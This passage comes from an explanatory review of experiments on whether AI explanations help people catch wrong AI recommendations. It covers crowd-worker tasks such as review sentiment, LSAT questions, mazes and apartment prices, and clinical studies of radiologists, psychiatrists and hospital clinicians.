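The confidence score was a hard baseline to beat. The classifier made one mistake on the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident and seven on the other 25. Someone who followed it on the first 25 and scored 82% on the rest unaided would get 89% overall, the same as the baseline group. This assumes that people find the classifier's doubtful cases no harder than the others, which is probably optimistic. Because every group that got help saw the score, the experiment cannot show what explanations would add to a recommendation shown without it.

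The overall averages combine two opposite effects. When the AI was right, people shown one-sided explanations were more accurate than people shown only the confidence score. When it was wrong, they were less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions. An earlier pilot on beer reviews, with 50 people per condition and a simpler classifier, had found the same pattern. Because a review has only two possible labels, lower accuracy on wrong recommendations means greater overreliance. This doesn't always hold for the LSAT questions, which have four options, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one.

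A large increase in overreliance can disappear from the average because wrong recommendations are rare. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the change in the team's accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{team}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the changes in accuracy on right and wrong recommendations. The total is zero when the loss on wrong recommendations is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the gain on right ones. At 84%, this ratio is 84/16, or 5.25. For example, 100 people who judge 50 reviews each make 4,200 decisions with right advice and 800 with wrong advice. A gain of one point on right advice adds 42 correct decisions, and a loss of 5.25 points on wrong advice removes 42. Overreliance would have risen by more than five points, and the team's accuracy would not have changed at all.

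The ratio depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. It is only 1.9 for the LSAT questions and 6.7 for Lai and Tan's classifier. The same explanation can therefore look helpful, useless or harmful in different studies. If an explanation adds 1 point to the team's accuracy when the advice is right and subtracts 5.25 points when it is wrong, the overall effect is a gain of about 0.7 points with an AI that is right 95% of the time and a loss of about 0.9 points with one that is right 70% of the time. An explanation that seemed neutral in a trial could do harm after release if the AI were used on harder cases than those in the trial.

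Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. In medicine or the courts, one reason to keep a person in charge is to catch the system's errors, and an explanation that makes people worse at this does harm that the average doesn't show.

### The exception on book reviews

On the book reviews, one-sided explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the classifier's mistakes on this task and relied on it less after noticing a few. Participants' written comments give this some support. In a sample of them, 30% of the people who judged books had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beers and 11% for the LSAT. One person stopped taking its advice after two wrong answers.

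This account is incomplete. The people who saw only confidence scores judged the same reviews and received the same wrong recommendations and feedback, so if obvious mistakes made people wary, both groups should have become wary. The account can explain the difference between the groups only if the highlights made the mistakes easier to see or remember, which the study did not test. The paper is also inconsistent about the mistakes. Its results section describes them as cases that most unaided people got right, but its discussion states that the classifier's errors overlapped with people's errors more often on books than on the other tasks. If they did overlap, people would have found the mistakes harder to spot.

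The difference between tasks may simply reflect which items were used. All participants in a task judged the same items, and only eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions came with wrong recommendations. With a hundred people per group, the averages for those 23 items are precise, but they are weak evidence about other items. A few book reviews with obviously unconvincing highlighted words could have produced the exception, and a few especially persuasive items could have exaggerated the harm on the other tasks. The finding that explanations did not improve overall accuracy is firmer than the finding for any one set of mistakes because it rests on 120 items.

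Participants tended to like the more polished explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those given hand-picked adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those given only confidence scores. The figures were 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, but the differences are large compared with those in accuracy. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would have kept them.

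### Short arguments for wrong answers

The LSAT explanations were prose arguments, which makes them the closest thing in these experiments to the reasoning that language models write. Highlighting words would not have worked, since it cannot show that an answer is wrong because it contradicts something in the passage. Bansal and colleagues also found no automatic method that could produce reasonable explanations for such questions, so one of the researchers wrote them.

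The preparation book explained why each correct answer was correct, and the researcher cut these explanations to two sentences at most. The book had no arguments for the wrong answers, so the researcher made up one for each and matched it to the others in tone and length. Each question had four options, so three quarters of the arguments in the full set defended a wrong answer. Participants saw only the argument for the AI's first choice, or the arguments for its first two.

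The AI, a language-processing model trained to pick answers to questions of this type, supplied only the choice and the confidence score and had no part in writing these arguments. The arguments therefore could not be faithful to the AI's reasoning, even when they were sound. Participants read a good reason for the answer when the AI chose correctly, and the best short case a person could make for the wrong answer when it did not. In the one-sided condition, seven of the 20 questions came with such a case for a wrong answer and no opposing argument.

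Because the explanations matched in tone and length, participants had to follow the logic to detect a wrong answer and couldn't rely on noticing a clumsy or evasive argument. Few reported checking the AI's reasoning. Among the people who mentioned using the explanations, 17% of those who judged reviews did so, compared with 2% of those who answered LSAT questions. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because checking an argument takes more work than glancing at highlighted words.

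These arguments show how people respond to a competent case for a wrong answer, whoever makes it. They are less informative about explanations that reflect how a model actually works, because an accurate account of a bad inference might contain visible signs of the mistake. But the LIME highlights on the reviews came from the classifier's behaviour, and on the beer reviews they also made people worse at catching its errors, so the harm did not depend on a skilled person making the case.

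### Following too often, or at the wrong moments

People may accept too many wrong recommendations because they follow the AI too often in general, or because they follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separated these two sources of error in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and applied their method to the LSAT data.

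They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. The reliance level is the share of these disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Guo and colleagues then compare four scores:

- *B* is the score that people actually achieved.
- *R*₀ is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice between the two answers on every question.
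- *Rᵐ* is the best score possible for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but who picks the best occasions for it.

The two kinds of loss are then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_0}$$

Suppose a person disagrees with the AI on ten questions, and each of them is right on five. She would score five by always following the AI or by never following it, and ten by choosing correctly every time. She follows the AI six times, four times when it is right and twice when it is wrong. She scores seven, four from following the AI and three from keeping her own correct answers. The most she could have scored while following the AI six times is nine, by accepting all five of its right answers and one wrong one. Of the five points she could have gained over always or never following the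 AI, she therefore lost one (20%) by following it too often and two (40%) by following it on the wrong questions.

In the LSAT data, Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, whichever explanation they saw. This excess reliance reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. The human-AI teams did better than they would have by always or never following the AI, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

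The original finding still stands, because Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss includes most of the acceptances that the usual measure counts as overreliance. But the practical lesson changes. A general warning to trust the AI less would have recovered little of the lost accuracy, because people would have rejected right answers along with wrong ones. They needed help telling the two apart, which the written arguments did not provide.

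The estimates depend on strong assumptions. The method requires the answer each person gave before seeing the AI's, but Bansal and colleagues showed the recommendation from the start, so Guo and colleagues had to reconstruct what people would have answered. Their main calculation also treats the experimental data as the complete truth, so the ideal decision-maker effectively knows which answer is better on each question. No real person could come close to that, so the discrimination loss is probably overstated. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions.

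They also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment. Always following the classifier beat every real group, and even the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly higher. People had so little room to improve on the classifier that the experiment could hardly have shown complementary performance, however good the explanations were.

### Confidence charts and insulin rules

Two smaller studies used other kinds of explanation on AI systems that made many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They deliberately included many cases on which the classifier was unsure, which lowered its accuracy to 75%, compared with 65% for the participants. Each participant gave an answer first, then chose whether to keep it or use the classifier's.

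In the first experiment, with 72 people, half of the participants had to make this choice without seeing the classifier's answer. Some participants saw how confident the classifier was, for example that it was right eight times out of ten on similar individuals. They chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, whether or not they could see the answer, whereas people without this information chose it at about the same rate at every confidence level. But relying on the classifier more when it was more confident did not make their final answers more accurate. Participants were less accurate than the classifier at every level of confidence, so even when they were right to doubt it, they had no better answer of their own. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study had more to contribute, which may be why those who saw confidence scores did better than either people or the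 AI alone.

In the second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of SHAP values instead of a confidence score. Such a chart can show that the classifier is unsure, because the bars for and against a high income then nearly cancel out. But participants switched about as often on doubtful cases as on clear ones, much like people who saw no explanation, and their accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower. Only nine people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The result is a reason to doubt that people read uncertainty off such charts, but it is not evidence that the charts leave overreliance unchanged.

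Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, studied advice on insulin doses. Forty-five people without diabetes imagined that they had it and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them and was right two-thirds of the time. Its mistakes came from slightly wrong rules, such as recommending a higher dose when the temperature was above 31°C, although the correct threshold was 26°C. One group saw the relevant rule with each piece of advice, another saw two similar past situations, and a third saw the advice alone. All three groups first practised on 18 cases with feedback, so they had a chance to learn where the system went wrong.

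The rules accurately described a flawed system, so a participant who had worked out the correct threshold could have seen that the stated one was too high. Instead, both rules and past situations made people follow the advice more often, and neither significantly improved their accuracy. The increase for rules is barely significant (p = 0.049) and depends on leaving out one participant in the rules group, who followed the advice only a third of the time. The evidence for past situations is much stronger (p < 0.001), though both results come from groups of about 15.

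Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations seem to persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. Their measure does not establish this, because it counts how often people followed any advice, right or wrong. The groups with explanations were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the group without. Since there were only two possible answers, at least half of the additional advice they followed must have been right. The rest may have been wrong, as with the beer reviews and the LSAT, but the published totals are also consistent with all of it being right.

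A separate experiment by the same researchers tested what 45 other people learned from the explanations. Those who saw rules were better at naming the factor behind the system's advice and felt they understood the system better. They were not significantly better at predicting what it would advise in a new situation, and across all participants, feeling that they understood the system was unrelated to success on either test. A person with this kind of knowledge can say why the system recommended a higher dose without being able to tell whether the recommendation was right.

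## Are professionals harder to mislead than lay users?

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers, students or other volunteers, but researchers worry most about systems that advise doctors, judges and other specialists. Expertise could protect these people in two ways. A radiologist may know that a diagnosis is wrong whatever explanation comes with it, and she may also see that the explanation is bad.

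Wrong advice can do harm by itself, and an explanation can add to the harm. To separate the two effects, researchers have to measure accuracy in three conditions: without advice, with wrong advice alone, and with wrong advice plus an explanation. Then

$$\text{harm from the advice} = A_{\text{no advice}} - A_{\text{wrong advice}}$$

$$\text{further harm from the explanation} = A_{\text{wrong advice}} - A_{\text{wrong advice, explained}}$$

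where *A* is accuracy. Many clinical experiments lack at least one of these conditions. They also tend to compare specialists with less experienced colleagues, not with lay people, so they show whether more expertise helps but not how doctors compare with crowd workers.

### Specialists accept wrong advice too

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis and a list of findings, which served as something like an explanation. The diagnosis was wrong in two of the eight cases, and for these the researchers made up plausible findings to support it. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced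 radiologist.

Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both, compared with 42% and 17% of the other physicians. Everyone saw exactly two wrong diagnoses, so radiologists accepted about 50% of them and the other physicians about 62%. If the published gaps between right and wrong advice are in percentage points, radiologists also accepted more of the right advice, about 90% compared with about 75%. That would mean they were better at telling good advice from bad, rather than more sceptical in general. Guo and colleagues found that the people who answered LSAT questions were poor at this.

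Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible", which suggests that some doctors are gullible and others are not. Two wrong diagnoses per person are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter would have accepted both and a quarter rejected both, which is close to what happened. The personal characteristics the researchers measured also didn't predict susceptibility.

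Stated opinions again predicted behaviour poorly. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought it came from an AI system, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses.

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues found a larger benefit from experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

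| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so checking only those cases would not have shown the benefit of experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

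Other studies have found less consistent benefits. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) reviewed four commonly studied influences on how clinicians work with AI: their expertise, their attitude to AI, whether the system provides explanations and whether its output is correct. Clinicians' attitudes and the correctness of the output had the most consistent effects. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), which included experienced and inexperienced clinicians, accuracy was 62.5% when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not.

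*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) concludes that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Its participants made a simplified choice between giving and withholding a treatment. The researchers did not tell them whether the system had been validated, so they may have assumed it was reliable.

None of these results isolates the effect of an explanation. Gaube and colleagues gave every group both a suggested diagnosis and supporting findings, so the 50% of wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted could reflect difficult X-rays, the suggested diagnosis, the invented findings or all three. The study may also have exaggerated the problem, because participants were expected to finish it online in 10 to 15 minutes and more than 70% of them were under 35.

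### What the explanation adds

Two large clinical experiments included all three conditions. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. For each patient, five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants as best (1 point), fair (0.5) or poor (0) choices. A clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they picked.

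Every clinician saw 17 scenarios: five without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with a wrong one. The wrong recommendations were drugs with the lowest rating. In one scenario, the simulated system ranked venlafaxine first for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although published guidelines recommend other drugs over it for such patients. The researchers presented each recommendation as the work of a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable any one system was.

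The recommendations came with one of four levels of explanation:

- Some had no explanation.
- Some had a placebo, which stated only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnostic codes.
- Some listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- Some gave relevant rules for prescribing, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

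Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it, although the system alone would have scored 0.667. Correct recommendations raised their score to 0.384, which was not a significant improvement, while incorrect ones lowered it significantly, to 0.299.

When the recommendation was wrong, the score was 0.298 with no explanation and 0.262 with a list of patient features. Jacobs and colleagues emphasise that only the second score was significantly lower than the score without advice, and conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse. But that comparison combines the harm from the wrong recommendation with the harm from the explanation. The wrong recommendation alone accounts for 0.059 of the total fall of 0.095, and the explanation for the other 0.036. The explanation's effect was not statistically significant, and at about 0.1 standard deviations it was smaller than the 0.2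 that the researchers calculated they could reliably detect. Explanations based on patient features may therefore do some further harm, but this experiment was too small to establish it.

Clinicians given wrong recommendations did no worse with the other two kinds of explanation than with none, scoring 0.311 with the placebo and 0.327 with the prescribing rules. Jacobs and colleagues had far more participants than the earlier placebo studies, and they found no sign that a placebo explanation makes clinicians follow bad advice.

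The clinicians' low scores raise a doubt about the whole experiment. They averaged 0.357, while choosing a merely fair drug every time would have scored 0.5. The five specialists all came from the north-eastern United States, so their preferences may have differed from good practice elsewhere. Alternatively, participants may have had less expertise than their job titles suggest, or put little effort into an online survey they found through social media and completed for a $20 gift card.

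The other experiment tested whether explanations could help clinicians recognize a biased AI system. Jabbour and colleagues published it in 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. As The Hospitalist reported, each participant judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Participants assessed two patients without help and then six with the AI system's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to receive explanations with the predictions and 231 to receive predictions alone.

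Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays that showed which regions the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for the biased models marked irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

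These explanations were therefore faithful to the model and should have revealed the bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the fault was obvious and expected participants to notice it. Biased predictions lowered participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not significant. Without heat maps, most of the drop came from diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this. The accurate model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

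| Participants | No advice | Wrong or biased advice alone | The same advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians choosing antidepressants (score from 0 to 1) | 0.357 | 0.298 | 0.262 (patient features), 0.311 (placebo), 0.327 (prescribing rules) |
| Hospital clinicians diagnosing lung and heart disease | 73% | about 62% | about 64% |

In both experiments, bad advice clearly did harm, and explanations made no reliable difference in either direction. On the beer review and LSAT tasks, by contrast, one-sided explanations made crowd workers less accurate when the AI was wrong. Professional training may not explain this difference, because the tasks, explanations and statistical power also differed.

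The heat map result is especially surprising next to Nourani and colleagues' experiment, in which students quickly lost confidence in a classifier whose red boxes marked the background instead of the cat. Anyone can see that a box around the grass is irrelevant to identifying a cat. But a coloured patch over a bone shows only which part of the image influenced the model, not what the model detected there, and a clinician could easily suppose that it had detected something in the lung behind. Jabbour similarly observes that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating before they can use it. Expertise helps even less when the explanation conceals the fault, as it did for the law students who judged a bail model in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study.

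More recent reviews add a few experiments that compare advice with and without explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without help, then with an AI's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a map of the image regions behind it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not significant. As with the beer reviews, the average could combine a gain when the AI was right with a loss when it was wrong.

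In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), an explanation did not significantly increase how closely participants followed the AI's suggestions. Several commented that the patient features it listed seemed physiologically implausible, which suggests that some professionals examine explanations. Those features could still reflect a real pattern that doctors do not know about.

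Some evidence also favours explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, cites one in which researchers varied whether the advice given to clinicians was right. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones than those who saw none. However, the review lists this study among three in which reliance on the AI was associated with overreliance, automation bias (accepting automated advice despite evidence against it) or confirmation bias. The overall improvement may therefore hide the same trade-off.

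### Less experienced clinicians respond more to explanations

Where explanations have changed clinicians' decisions or opinions, the effect has usually been clearest among those with less experience. In a second study of chest X-rays, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct advice, sometimes with an annotation on the image marking the problem. The annotations raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12).

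The apparent benefit for non-specialists alone is uncertain, because the two increases are fairly close and the main analysis did not test whether they differed. Because all the advice was correct, a physician who accepted it without looking would have scored perfectly, so the study cannot show whether the annotations informed people or merely persuaded them.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of features. Doctors reviewed the explanations during development, and the researchers added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses significantly more accurately. Senior clinicians became more confident,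 as the junior clinicians did, even though their accuracy hardly changed.

Agreement with medical knowledge also makes an explanation more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If the model has relied on something that makes no medical sense, a method that rules out such explanations may hide this from the only people qualified to notice it.

*Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) examined stated trust as well as decisions. In the study, 25 residents and 19 specialists in cardiology interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For each ECG, a simulated AI proposed a diagnosis and then gave a written explanation. The diagnosis was right for 14 of the 20 ECGs. A cardiologist had written all the explanations and made eight of them incorrect or partly irrelevant. Only six diagnoses were wrong, so at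 least two right diagnoses came with a faulty explanation.

Trust in such systems rose significantly among the less experienced readers but not among the experts. The less experienced readers also thought more highly of the explanations. The AI was considerably more accurate than the average reader, so people who began with little skill had good reason to value its help. These differences therefore do not necessarily mean that the less experienced readers were easier to fool.

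More worryingly, readers as a whole rated the faulty explanations almost as highly as the correct ones. The difference was not significant (p = 0.40), although with 20 cases only a large difference would have been. Readers who rated the explanations highly also changed their diagnoses more often. This correlation was stronger for changes from wrong to right than for changes from right to wrong, where it was not significant.

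Readers recorded one diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer and another after seeing its explanation, so the experiment could have isolated the effect of the explanations. But Cabitza and colleagues do not report accuracy at these two points, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate how much the explanations contributed to trust from how much the advice itself did.

### Being skilled and claiming to be

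All these studies classify people by job, seniority or years of practice. A designer who wanted to adapt explanations to each user might instead ask people how well they know the subject. *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) compared self-reported knowledge with measured skill among 529 crowd workers.

Participants played a game in which three diners each order a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster, then split the bill equally. Lobster earns a player more points in any single round, but everyone does better if all three order hotdogs. The other two diners were simulated and tended to copy the participant's previous order. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended a dish when participants moved the mouse over the Guru's picture. It also showed some participants a bar chart of each dish's expected points.

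After training, participants took an 11-question test of how well they understood the game. They had already rated their familiarity with games of this type. Those who claimed more familiarity did worse on the test, with a correlation of about −0.3. They also expressed more trust in the Dining Guru but followed its advice less often.

The bar chart's effect depended on how much familiarity participants had claimed. Among the quarter who claimed the least, it raised the share of rounds in which they followed the advice from about 30% to 40%. This probably helped them, because even the adviser version with the most errors chose the better dish about as often as participants did (60% against 59%), and the version without errors did so 78% of the time. Among the quarter who claimed the most, the chart did not lead them to follow the advice more often, but it lowered their awareness of the state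 of the game, which the researchers tested by asking how often the other diners had returned each kind of order.

Schaffer and colleagues call this second effect automation bias. The overconfident participants lost track of the game but did not rely on the adviser any more than before, so the name is misleading if it suggests that explanations made them accept bad advice. The researchers attribute the effect to the chart giving these participants too much information to handle.

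The researchers interpret claimed familiarity as a sign of overconfidence. But careless participants who tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire would produce much the same pattern. They would claim to know the game and to trust the adviser, then do badly on the test and pay little attention to the advice. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question, but this would not catch everyone who answered carelessly.

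The clinicians who chose antidepressants showed a very similar pattern. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Clinicians who claimed more familiarity found the recommendations more useful and felt more confident, but they were less accurate. A fifth of the clinicians claimed to be extremely familiar with machine learning, a surprisingly large share for a group of mostly psychiatrists in 2019.

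Self-reported familiarity is therefore a poor guide to who needs protection from misleading explanations. A short test that includes some wrong recommendations would directly measure how well people recognize them.

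## Why do explanations fail to warn, and when do they succeed?

The heat maps for the biased hospital models marked irrelevant features, yet clinicians who saw them did little better than those who did not. Researchers have suggested three reasons why people overlook such warnings. A display may hold so much information that people miss what is odd about the case. Checking an explanation may take more effort than people think it is worth. Or people may barely read explanations and simply take their presence as a sign that the system is competent.

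### Information overload

Rudin recommends models that people can read for themselves. These should do better than explanations if explanations fail because they describe the model inaccurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this prediction in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four preregistered experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in total.

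Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. Some also saw the formula behind the prediction, while for others the model was a black box. The formula used either two of the facts or all eight. In the two-feature version, the price in dollars was

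$$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

This formula was the whole model, so as an explanation it was perfectly faithful.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. For each of 12 more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, an oddity the model did not account for. The researchers had invented one of these, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model's formula gives 3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the prediction would have been $816,000, so two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone would want added $700,000. Participants who saw the formula could have worked this out.

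Instead, they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who saw only the prediction (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The effect was small, as the published variances imply an average gap of about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations. The apartment had never been sold, so the only evidence that $1.5 million was too much is common sense and the lower estimates from people who had no model.

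The other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Seeing the model's formula did not significantly change how closely people followed its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also report that people who saw the formula estimated the apartment's price less accurately. These findings are hard to reconcile, because for estimates between the true price and the model's prediction, being less accurate means being closer to the prediction.

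The formula helped people understand the model, and those who saw the two-feature version were best at guessing its predictions. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than the group shown the eight-feature model as a black box, even though participants would on average have done better by simply adopting its price. Being able to predict the model's output therefore didn't lead them to use it better when it was right. When it was badly wrong, they used it slightly worse than the black-box group did.

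The later experiments tested possible reasons for this. The second, with 750 people, divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants, and the result was the same. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the price of every apartment before hearing about the model, and could revise their estimates after seeing its predictions. The gap on the three-bathroom apartment was then no longer statistically significant (p = 0.847).

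In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a red warning about an apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than those who didn't. The warning moved both groups further from those prices. The formula no longer made a detectable difference for the 726-square-foot apartment (p = 0.996). For a more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference was about half as large as without the warning and no longer significant (p = 0.101).

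Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula overloaded people with numbers, so they missed the odd layout. The results also fit another interpretation, in which the formula made the high price seem justified. A figure of $350,000 per bathroom sounds like a fact about the market, and a reader who accepts it has less reason to object to the total. A red warning would counteract that impression as well as restore attention. The researchers did not record what participants had noticed.

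Two coefficients are also not much to take in. If overload were the cause, eight coefficients should have done more harm than two, but the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught the model's mistakes. Among the groups given a model, people who saw all eight coefficients made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments, which gives some support to overload. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments.

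Whichever interpretation is right, the warning helped, and a designer could copy it. To give such a warning, a system only has to detect that a case is unlike its training data, not that its answer is wrong.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often choose to accept advice without checking it, because checking costs more effort than it seems to be worth. A simplified version of their argument, in which a check always catches a mistake and leads to the right answer, is that checking pays when

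$$(1-p)\,v > c$$

Here *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *v* is the value of a correct answer and *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units. An explanation can reduce overreliance only if it lowers *c*. It will help little if the task is easy enough to solve without it, or if the task is hard and the explanation is just as hard to follow. The researchers think most earlier studies found no benefit because following their explanations took about as much effort as doing the tasks.

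To test this, they used small (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and large (50 by 50) mazes. The simulated system was right 80% of the time. Of the 340 participants in the first study, half saw only the recommended exit, and half also saw the coloured line marking the route to it.

Among people who saw only the recommendation, overreliance was higher in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The coloured line reduced overreliance in the large mazes but did not detectably reduce it in the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in the medium mazes too, so their account only partly predicted where explanations would start to help. In the large mazes, the line also made people's answers more accurate, although this analysis was exploratory.

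The second study replaced the line with written directions (such as "left, up, right"), which contained the same information but took much longer to follow. In medium and large mazes, people who got directions accepted more wrong exits than people who got the line, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

A third, smaller study tried to make mistakes obvious. Every path to a wrong exit crossed a wall, and the rest of the path after the crossing turned blue. Overreliance fell to zero, but only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong recommendations each, so the true rate could still be several per cent. The design is also hard to apply elsewhere, because a program that can detect that its path crosses a wall could discard the path and look for another. The study therefore shows how people respond when told about an error, but not how a system could warn them about errors it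 hasn't detected.

A larger reward for correct answers also reduced overreliance in a fourth study, in which 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. With a system that is wrong 20% of the time, checking every maze would earn an extra 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and ten cents at the higher one. The coloured line reduced overreliance further. A fifth study measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. They gave up more for the coloured line than for written directions, and more for the line in medium mazes than in small ones.

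These experiments are good evidence that people adjust how hard they check, but the account is less convincing for older results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' study because judging reviews was too easy and the arguments about LSAT questions were too hard to follow. An account that allows both reasons can explain almost any failure after the fact. It also implies that when an explanation is not worth checking, people should behave as though it were not there, as they did with the written directions. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes, which effort alone does not explain.

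The mazes were also unusual because every wrong recommendation came with an explanation containing an error that a patient reader was certain to find. A bar chart of SHAP values or a highlighted word in a review may not reveal a mistake, even to a patient reader.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommended answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld compare the helpful cases to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution may take impossibly long but checking a proposed one is quick. Similarly, tracing a marked path through a maze is faster than searching for the way out.

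The same type of explanation can pass this test in one task and fail it in another. Suppose a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and marks a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. Anyone who reads the sentence can confirm the answer. Another system might classify a film review as positive and mark a passage praising the special effects. The passage is genuine and may well have driven the prediction, but the reviewer could go on to call the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to find out, just as she would have without the explanation.

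Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

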